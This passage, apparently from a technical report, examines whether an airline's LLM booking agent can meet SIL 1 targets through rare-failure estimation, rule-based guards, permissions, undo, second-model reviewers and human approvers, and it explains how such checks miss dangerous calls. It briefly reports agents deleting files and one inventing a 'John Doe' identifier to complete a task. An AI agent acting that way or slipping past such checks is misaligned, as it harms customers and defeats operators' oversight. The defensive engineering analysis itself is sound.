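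Assessors who can say more about the likely failure rate can still make a claim after a failure, but they often need a longer test. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor starts by considering every failure probability equally likely, the test needs 4,602 demands without a failure. Salako and Muhammad instead specified only how likely the failure probability was to fall in each of three ranges, which raised the requirement to 46,861. With one failure, the totals were 9,229 for the uniform prior and 52,320 for the three-range prior. The conservative method keeps the airline from relying on beliefs it can't justify, but it is not a reliable way to shorten a test.

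### Making rare failures common enough to measure

Since 2025, researchers have developed methods for estimating the probability of rare language model failures without waiting for them to occur. Security testers search for requests that make a model misbehave, but finding a failure doesn't establish how likely it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

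Stress sampling, which statisticians call *importance sampling*, uses a copy of the model that engineers have altered to fail more often. Suppose the altered agent sends the season-wide cancellation in one run out of ten, and this output is a million times more probable in the altered model than in the original. The original's rate is then one in ten million. In practice the ratio varies between outputs, so engineers use token probabilities to calculate how probable each failed output is in both models, then divide the original's probability by the altered model's. They add up the results and divide by the total number of runs to estimate the original's failure rate.

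Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a fixed pattern to the internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They first sampled the unaltered models directly. When they took only the most probable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Stress sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 runs.

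Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion, which covers the range the airline needs. For some events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But they tested it on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events included particular tokens appearing, not bookings being deleted. With 128 runs per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. If an estimate fell exactly at the SIL 1 limit, the true rate could therefore be well outside it.

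Engineers can also measure a failure where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models fine-tuned to suppress a failure, such as writing code that leaks information about secret tokens through the time it takes to compare them. They reversed the effect of the fine-tuning until the failure became frequent, measured how steeply its rate was changing, and extended that trend back to the fine-tuned model. They combined this with a stress-sampling estimate from the same runs.

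With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured values. Before using it, the researchers typically saw no failures in 2,000 runs of either the original or the retrained model, so they could not tell whether the training had helped. They argue that a count of zero does not give a failure rate, and they cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports one unwanted behaviour in 0.0% of samples, as an example of current practice. The airline's SIL 1 limit is still about 80 times lower than the lowest rates in their tests.

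These three methods estimate how often a model fails on a given request or set of requests. The airline also needs to know about requests it hasn't seen, especially if it runs the agent at temperature zero, where most of the variation comes from the requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of failure for each request in a small sample. It puts the ten highest probabilities on a scale where the extremes should rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of requests. It then fits a line to them and extends it to predict the failure probability of the worst request in a larger set.

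In tests involving dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts made from 900 requests predicted the risk of the worst request among 90,000 to within a factor of ten. Of all the forecasts of the worst request in these misuse tests, 34% underestimated the risk. The longest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, which would take an airline from 25,000 recorded requests to 25 million. But the method requires future requests to come from the same mix as the sample, so a new route or a determined attacker could invalidate the forecast.

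An airline that rents its model can seldom run stress sampling itself, because the method needs the full token probabilities and often the model's weights. The supplier could run the tests with the airline's instructions and tools. Someone would still have to write a program that recognises dangerous calls. Such a program can easily catch a missing date, but it is hard to make it catch a flight on the wrong night.

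Even then, a bad result would be more trustworthy than a good one. If the supplier finds that an ordinary request produces a dangerous call once in 10,000 runs, the airline has good reason to reject the agent. But an estimate below the target could be too low, because the altered model may never have produced the kind of failure that matters.

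## Fixed rules, restricted permissions and undo

If conventional software stops dangerous writes, the airline does not have to prove that its agent is reliable. The protection then comes from the database permissions, the guard's rules and the ability to undo a write that gets past both.

### One refund, from call to log

Suppose Friday's flight 214 is cancelled and a passenger asks for a refund. The agent calls the refund tool with her booking code and the amount, €180.

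The database performs the *permission check*. The refund tool logs in with its own account, which can add a refund record and change a booking's status but cannot delete bookings or alter tables, even if the guard has a fault. Giving each account only the permissions its task needs is called *least privilege*. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) find a related idea behind many recent designs, which enforce boundaries through the structure of the system rather than through instructions in a prompt.

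An agent's limits should be set in the database because a tool's own settings may not work. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested DBHub, a program that connects agents to databases. Version 0.22.2 changed data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. A database account without write permission should have blocked the change in both versions.

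For the *rule check*, the guard itself looks up the booking. It confirms that the booking belongs to the passenger who is logged in, that the refund is no more than she paid, less any earlier refunds, and that it is below the €500 cap.

The tool then opens a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. It locks the booking so that no other program can change it, adds the refund record and marks the booking as refunded. Before the transaction ends, the guard counts the changed rows. If it finds anything other than one booking and one refund, it triggers a *rollback*, in which the database discards the changes. The rule check covers only the request, but this count measures the call's actual effect, so a cancellation without a date would show up as thousands of changed bookings.

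If the count is right, the database *commits* the transaction, which makes both changes permanent and visible at the same time. The guard recorded the call in a *log* before the tool executed it, and now adds the outcome, the old and new values, and the versions of the rules and the tool. Neither the agent nor the tool can edit the log. If the log is unavailable, the tool should refuse the call, because staff would not have the old values they need to reverse a mistake.

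No money has moved yet. The refund is only a record, which the payment system will collect later.

### What the rules cannot see

| Rule | Example it blocks | Example it allows |
|---|---|---|
| A refund may not exceed €500 or what the customer paid, less earlier refunds | A €5,000 refund | A €180 refund to the wrong customer |
| A call may change only one booking, unless every affected flight and date is on the list of withdrawn flights | A cancellation without a date | 180 calls that each move one passenger to the wrong night |
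| No account that the agent's tools use may change the schema, the database's structure of tables and columns | Removing the bookings table | Blanking out meal requests, one booking at a time |
| The agent may make no more than 100 writes an hour | A program stuck in a loop | 83 wrong writes an hour |

Suppose a travel agency asks an airline's agent to refund Maria Santos, but two of the agency's customers on flight 214 have that name and the agent picks the wrong one. Every rule permits the refund because the agency is allowed to manage both bookings, the amount is under the cap and only one booking changes. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, meaning their son, but the agent might pay another Bob. Under the paper's rule, the user must confirm any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member. This works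 because someone can list the family in advance, but the airline has no similar list that would identify which Maria Santos the agency meant.

A refund to one wrong customer does not meet the definition of a dangerous write. The guard could therefore achieve its safety integrity level (SIL) even if such refunds happened every week, so the airline has to count and control them separately.

Rules that inspect only the text of a call can also miss a change in what the call does. Kim and Kang give the example of GitHub's server for agents, which can create code repositories. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a call that omits the privacy field, but the older version creates a public repository and the newer one creates a private repository. If the model writes the call for the newer version and it reaches the older one, perhaps because engineers have rolled back an update, a project the user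 meant to keep private becomes public.

Filling in the field explicitly prevented this reversal in their tests. The airline should likewise require the date in its cancellation tool. The guard should reject a call if the tool's version has changed since the agent wrote the call. Counting rows inside the transaction adds further protection, because the count reflects what the installed version did.

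### Dividing the risk target

SIL 1 allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 11.4 years. Suppose the agent makes 730,000 writes a year and one in 10,000 is dangerous. That is 73 dangerous writes a year, so to meet SIL 1 the guard would have to catch all but one of the roughly 833 dangerous writes in 11.4 years.

| Dangerous proposals | Demands a year | Share the guard may miss |
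|---|---|---|
| 1 write in 100,000 | 7.3 | 1 in 83 |
| 1 write in 10,000 | 73 | 1 in 833 |
| 1 write in 1,000 | 730 | 1 in 8,330 |
| Every write | 730,000 | 1 in 8.3 million |

Every row except the last depends on an assumption about the agent. An airline that uses the one-in-833 figure relies on the agent to propose no more than 73 dangerous writes a year, which puts the agent at usage level C.

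The stricter target is easier to test for a guard than for an agent. To show with 95% confidence that a guard misses no more than one dangerous call in 833, engineers need about 2,500 dangerous test calls without a miss. For one in 8.3 million, they need about 25 million, which would take about seven hours at one millisecond per check. But nobody has a representative sample of the dangerous calls that the guard will receive in service.

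A guard that misses one demand in 833 would qualify for SIL 2 under the per-demand limits, but those limits apply only to functions needed no more than once a year. At 73 demands a year, the guard operates in what IEC 61508 calls *high-demand mode*, so engineers must use the hourly limits, under which it barely reaches SIL 1.

Hourly failure limits suit parts that wear out. Suppose a protective relay fails once every 11.4 years on average. At 73 demands a year, the next demand comes about five days after the failure and causes harm, and somebody then replaces the relay. The plant would still have roughly one harmful event per relay failure at 730 demands a year, so the hourly failure rate describes the relay itself.

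A guard with a missing rule is faulty from the first day and lets through every call that the rule would have blocked. If the rule would have blocked one in 100 dangerous proposals, the guard misses 0.73 a year, about eight times the limit. With ten times as many dangerous proposals, the same guard would miss ten times as many. The hourly figure therefore depends on the agent and the requests as well as the guard. Periodic tests are also less useful than they are for finding a worn relay, because they reveal a missing rule only if someone has thought to test a call that it would have blocked.

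If a guard's code is correct, it misses only the dangerous calls that analysts failed to foresee in the hazard analysis. To meet the target of one in 833, these must make up no more than 0.12% of the dangerous calls the agent proposes. A review can show that the code enforces every listed rule, but not that the list is this complete. An assessor would therefore have to judge how thoroughly the analysts worked, without a measured miss rate.

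### How well rule-based guards perform

AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues' language, lets people write rules without changing the agent. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, which may be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prepared action or have the model reconsider. The software checks the agent's actions before they take effect, which adds only milliseconds.

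In one test, the researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent wrote programs for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories, the programs did not contain the flaw requested. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, which fits the published figure of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

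The test favoured the rules, because the researchers wrote them from descriptions of the risks it covered. It also doesn't show whether the rules prevent the deletion of sensitive files, the category most relevant to the airline, because the agent refused all 30 of those instructions and the rules were never needed.

In simulated household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The agent's success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. But when OpenAI's o1 wrote the household rules from examples, the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous cases.

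The handwritten rules for the coding agent missed about 9%, about 70 times the share that the airline could accept with 73 demands a year. Guarding four tools should be much easier than guarding a coding agent, which can write almost any program. Still, these results give the airline no reason to assume that its analysts will think of 832 of every 833 dangerous calls.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan before the agent executes any of it. For each step, the plan lists the tool, parameters and permissions, and whether the step is irreversible. Nine fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions and operations with a very broad scope, and a separate check searches the parameters for passwords and sensitive data. A small statistical model estimates the plan's risk from nine features. NEXUS then allows the plan, blocks it, requires the user to confirm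 it or returns it for revision.

NEXUS achieved an F1 score of 0.949 out of 1 on 128 artificial cases. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe plans that were caught. The fixed rules alone did equally well. The risk estimate helped NEXUS choose the intended response, which it did in 64% of cases, compared with 37% for the rules alone. The median check took 0.2 milliseconds.

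On AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts, the score was only 0.591, again with no gain over rules alone. Harmful and harmless plans often used the same tools, so their structure did not distinguish them. The airline's guard has the same problem with a cancellation that the passenger did not want.

The risk estimate also affects certification because it brings machine learning back into the safety function. The formula has only nine inputs, so engineers could probably verify it under the existing standards. However, when a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, a low estimate turns a block into a request for confirmation. An airline could simplify its safety case by letting the estimate add restrictions but never relax them.

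### Blocked calls and completed tasks

A guard that blocked every call would prevent every dangerous write, but it would also stop the agent from doing useful work. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that blocking unsafe actions is not enough to ensure that tasks are completed safely. They rate the certainty of the evidence for this conclusion as very low because it comes from a single study.

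*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. A language-model checker intercepted up to 94% of the calls that broke the rules, but the agents completed at most about 5% of the tasks without a violation.

Without the checker, the agents safely completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks. Adding it did not lower the average for either model on either set of tasks, so the low figure does not show that blocking did harm. The models were weak to begin with, completing at most 29% of tasks even when violations were allowed. These results contradict a table in the survey that summarises the finding as enforcement reducing safe success. The checker did increase the amount of text the models had to process, by a factor of 2 to 2.8.

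Newer agents do much better, although the tests differ. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses fixed rules to score whether an agent establishes every requirement before it takes a consequential action. The best combination of model and software, Claude-5 in Claude Code, got 67.2% of cases entirely right. An airline using an agent at that level would still need people to finish many of the cases.

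The most common violation Sah and colleagues found in retail was an invented identifier. In one case, a customer did not want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool found an account under that name, and the agent completed the task on it. The researchers propose a fixed rule that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier lookup. The rule would also have to cover the inputs to the lookup itself, because this lookup returned a genuine account number and later calls using that number would have passed.

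A guard can also help the agent find a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which applies the rules while the model is generating a call and steers the model towards a call that complies. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. An airline that rents its model may not be able to intervene at that stage, but its guard can at least send the agent a message that a cancellation needs a date. If the next attempt also fails, the case should go to staff, because the passenger may still be booked on a withdrawn flight. The software in the study by Sah and colleagues accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections so that the experiment could continue, but a guard in service must never do this.

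### The argument for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a guard in a single layer can never be enough. In their view, a safe action must follow the user's intentions and the operator's policy, suit the current state of the world, and stay within safe limits while it happens. The information needed to judge these conditions arrives at different times, so they conclude that an agent needs at least three layers, each certified separately.

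In one example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms, check that the residents are drinking enough and not disturb anyone who is resting. The *user layer* checks the plan before the robot observes anything, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The *operational layer* removes a room from the plan when new information shows that it is closed for a clinical procedure. The *functional layer* stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

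Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single program making all these checks at the right times would still contain the same three layers, but with hidden boundaries, so assessors could not examine each layer separately. This is a good reason to make the boundaries visible. The argument also makes the claim that all three layers are necessary hard to refute, because any single guard that worked would count as three layers with hidden boundaries.

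The argument fits a database less well than a robot. Bensalem and colleagues insist on checking the user's intentions in advance because physical actions are generally irreversible, and they point out that a robot's path does not exist until it moves. A database can make a change provisionally, let the guard inspect the result and then discard the change. For changes that stay inside the database, the airline can therefore follow the earlier check on the call with a second stage, which checks both the current state and the full effect within one transaction. The robot example becomes relevant again when an action has effects outside the database, as a payment does.

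They also calculate how much protection the layers guarantee together. If the layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, all three work with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. For example, if each layer works 99% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 3%, so all three work at least 97% of the time. The layers don't have to be independent, because the formula assumes the worst case, in which their failures never coincide.

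For the robot, illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers give a guarantee of 0.77. If the operational layer drops from 0.90 to 0.75, the guarantee falls to 0.62, and improving both other layers to 0.99 raises it only to 0.73. At the airline, a 97% guarantee for each write would allow 2.5 unsafe writes an hour. Reaching the edge of SIL 1 would require each layer to fail on no more than one write in 25 million.

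The 97% bound is sound, but the paper also includes a second formula, which it wrongly calls a tighter lower bound. This formula adds back the probabilities that two layers fail together but leaves out the probability that all three do, so the result is an upper bound. For the robot, the formula gives 0.830, while the paper's exact calculation gives 0.826. An airline that used this formula could overstate its safety.

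The 97% bound applies when each layer handles a different danger, so that any failure can cause harm. If three layers can each stop the same dangerous write, harm occurs only when all three fail. If each is 99% reliable, together they are at least 99% reliable even if they always fail together, and 99.9999% reliable if they fail independently. The airline's rule check and row count can both stop a cancellation without a date. But both rely on the list of withdrawn flights, so a wrong entry on the list could make both fail, which is called a *common-cause failure*.

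### What a safe state is for data

An industrial plant can often reach a safe state by stopping, but stopping an agent does not correct the wrong bookings it has already written to a database, and passengers continue to act on them. A database is in a safe state if its records are correct or if staff can still correct them before anyone relies on them. This is the same test that decides when lost data count as harm. How long staff have to correct a record depends on the kind of write.

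Undoing dangerous writes can help meet the risk target. If staff reversed nine in ten of them before anyone relied on them, the guard could miss one in 83 instead of one in 833. The airline would need evidence for the nine-in-ten figure, and couldn't take credit for reversing mistakes that its staff wouldn't notice. If a wrong list of withdrawn flights misled both the guard and the staff, the two protections would fail together, and multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate the risk.

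**Transactions** are the cleanest way to undo changes, but they only work until the commit. The airline can't keep a transaction open for a whole conversation, because locked bookings would hold up the website and the check-in desks. A rebooking should therefore be a single tool call that adds the new seat and removes the old one in one transaction. If the new seat is on a partner airline, the partner's database is outside the transaction, so the tool should secure the new seat before giving up the old one.

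**Delayed deletion** extends the time for undoing a write from seconds to days. The cancellation tool marks a booking as cancelled, and a separate program, which the agent cannot run, removes it a week later. Railway introduced a similar 48-hour delay after the PocketOS deletion. Delayed deletion helps only if somebody notices the mistake during the delay. It doesn't protect information that the agent overwrites, such as a wheelchair request, so the database should also keep earlier values. Restoring a booking also doesn't recover the seat if the airline has already sold it to someone else.

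A **compensating action** is a new transaction that counteracts one already committed. If the agent has moved 180 passengers to the wrong night, conventional software can use the log to find their previous flights and move them back. It should first check whether each booking has changed since, because some passengers may already have fixed the problem themselves. It should also be safe to run twice, in case it stops halfway and has to be restarted. The guard would normally block a bulk change this large, so the correction needs a separate permission, which staff hold and the agent does not.

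### Backups under separate credentials

Backups are for damage that the log and delayed deletion can't repair, including damage caused by a fault in the guard itself. They protect against the agent only if neither it nor anything it can reach can delete them. When an agent deleted 48,218 files, its permissions covered both the working files and the stored versions, so the developer lost both. The airline should keep its backups under an account that neither the agent's tools nor the database's usual administrators can use, preferably in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period.

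The airline also has to practise restoring its backups. A backup program can report success every night and still leave out a table or produce a file that nobody can open. In a rehearsal, staff rebuild the database on another machine, compare it with the original and measure how long the work takes. If it takes nine hours, a restore started at midnight will finish too late for passengers who fly at 6 a.m.

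Restoring last night's copy over the live database would also erase every correct change made since, including up to 2,000 by the agent and many more by the website and staff. Many database systems keep a continuous record of changes, which engineers can use to reconstruct the data as it was just before a bad call. Even then, it is usually better to restore the old version alongside the live database and copy back only the damaged bookings. If a passenger has changed one of those bookings since, staff will have to decide which version is right.

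### Payments and other effects outside the database

Once the airline has sent a refund, rolling back the database removes the record but doesn't bring back the money. The airline would have to ask the customer or the bank to return it. An email telling 180 passengers that their flight has moved is also hard to undo, because a correction may arrive after some of them have cancelled their hotels.

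The airline can postpone such effects. In the €180 refund example, the transaction created only an instruction to pay. If the payment system waits two hours before acting on each instruction, staff can cancel a wrong one before the money is sent. During the wait, conventional software can compare the total of the pending refunds with the refunds expected for withdrawn flights. The payment system also needs to detect instructions it has already carried out, so that a repeated call doesn't pay the customer twice.

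A daily limit on total refunds caps the loss if nobody notices that the agent is issuing improper ones. At 100 refunds an hour and €500 each, the agent could authorise €50,000 an hour. A daily limit of €20,000 would stop it after 24 minutes. On a day with many cancelled flights, the same limit would delay legitimate refunds, so someone with the authority to raise it would have to be available.

Some writes can't be delayed or reliably undone. A passenger whose connection leaves in forty minutes needs a new boarding pass now, and once she is on the wrong aircraft, no compensating action will help her. The airline can't claim that undo reduces the risk of such writes, so the permissions and the guard have to meet the whole risk target. Close to departure, the airline can give the agent a tool that rebooks one passenger at a time, and leave changes to a whole flight to the operations department.

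## Second models and human approvers as checks

The guard cannot determine which Maria Santos the travel agency meant, or whether a passenger who wrote "forget about Friday" wanted to cancel. Those questions need judgement, so the airline could have a second language model review each call, or an employee approve it, before the tool executes it. Either check will catch some mistakes that fixed rules allow, but it adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

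### Redundancy and diversity

Engineers use *redundancy*, fitting a second part of the same kind, mainly against random hardware failures. They use *diversity*, doing the same job in different ways, against systematic failures, which identical parts would share. HSE, the British safety regulator, also wants protective systems not to share utilities or management, because one power cut or one bad maintenance procedure could disable them all.

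If two checks each miss one dangerous call in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same call 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000 dangerous calls. If a tenth of each check's misses instead have a shared cause that makes both miss the same call, that cause lets 0.001 of dangerous calls past both checks. The remaining misses coincide by chance in another 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of dangerous calls, which brings the total to 0.00108, or about one in 900.

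A third check with the same weakness would improve this only to about one in 1,000. Halving the shared part, from a tenth to a twentieth, would improve it to about one in 1,700 with no extra check. Looking for shared causes is therefore usually better than adding reviewers.

In this example, the second check misses 1% of all dangerous calls but nearly 11% of those that the first check missed. The same applies when the first "check" is the agent itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the overlap directly, by recording how often a verifier accepts the worker's actual errors.

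### TR 5469 on voting

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes three architectures for systems with a learned component. Engineers can add a conventional back-up that takes over when a monitor detects trouble, a supervisor that keeps the component within safe limits, or several learned models whose outputs go to a voter. When Egawa and Mariani presented the draft, they reserved voting for cases with neither a safe back-up nor safe limits.

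The airline can give a second model a veto instead of a vote because the guard sets limits and staff can take over a blocked case. If three independent models each miss one dangerous call in 100 and the majority decides, about one dangerous call in 3,400 gets through. Two such models with a veto each would let through one in 10,000. But every reviewer with a veto also blocks some correct calls.

For redundant models, TR 5469 suggests different development teams, training data, labelling rules and ways of formulating the problem. An airline that rents two models can't check how much training data they share, but it can formulate the problem differently for each. It could show the second model the conversation without the agent's tool call, ask which booking the passenger wants changed and how, and have conventional software compare the answer with the call.

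The second model should also have information that the agent did not use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of a worker and a judge that agree because both rely on the same outdated source. At the airline, that source could be yesterday's list of withdrawn flights. If the conversation never identified which Maria Santos the agency meant, a second model would also have to guess, so the agent should ask for the booking code.

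If engineers argue that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, TR 5469 advises them to demonstrate this through simulation. However, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the reliability target is extremely strict.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

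In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority's output. The method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and a comparator disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

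Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the number expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two cases, eight failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard enough that programmers working separately make the same mistakes there. They didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. They concluded that calculations that assume independence can overstate the method's reliability, but not that the method is useless.

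Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 predicted. The most common mistake, found in programs in all three languages, was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

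Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Voting could not correct a mistake that most of the group shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

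In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

### How often language models make the same mistake

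A second model at the airline would judge calls rather than write programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' answers, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the one with 349 models, where random choice would give 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not be more independent reviewers.

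Polling several models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provided no way to identify which one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared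 with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

Ambiguity is less of a problem in mathematics. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models fail together. An airline with several reviewers would therefore have to count how often they all fail together, rather than estimate it from pairs.

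For two reviewers, the correlation is enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both miss as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their separate miss rates. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activations. With one way of reading the activations, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, it rose slightly.

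The gain was small partly because these models made many mistakes, and about half of the overlap was due to chance. Correlation matters more when mistakes are rarer. If two reviewers each miss one call in 100, both miss one in 273 at a correlation of 0.36 and one in 374 at a correlation of 0.26. Using different families would then be worthwhile, though the rate would still be far from the one in 10,000 expected if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. These figures assume that the correlation stays the same when mistakes become rare, which nobody has shown.

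Some evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check agents' work against lists of requirements, which is closer to the airline's task than a quiz. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But if two checks each missed one case in 100 and shared only 16% of those misses, both would still miss about one case in 600.

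Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of them. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, still missing more than four in ten. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company was no better than the original model. The study is small, has one author, and has some gaps in its records.

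### What human approvers miss

A human approver seems less likely than a second model to share an agent's errors, though the approver still has to notice them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

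A classifier model blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, of which the testers caught six. Using both checks would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers also did worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the rest, so the two checks seem to miss some of the same kinds of commands.

Anthropic was explaining why it had stopped asking for most approvals, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own code and had less to lose than an airline employee would. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests people read more carefully when a request is less routine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

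Better presentation may not be enough to make human approvers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people used it and found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The groups were small, but approvers at the airline could plausibly make the same mistake, because every call comes with a fluent explanation.

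*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched to automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. The airline's approval screen should therefore show the guard's own count, such as "cancels 14,600 bookings on 92 dates", alongside the text of the call.

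The number of requests also matters. At one minute each, approving all 2,000 daily writes would take 33 hours of staff time a day. If one write in 10,000 is dangerous, staff would see a dangerous one every five days. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and argues that a guard that refers five actions a day to a person can be safer than one that refers 500. Its argument relies on modelling, not on observations of reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has proposed asking people only about high-impact or uncertain actions. The airline could start by requiring approval for any call that affects more than one booking.

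### What an assessor could credit

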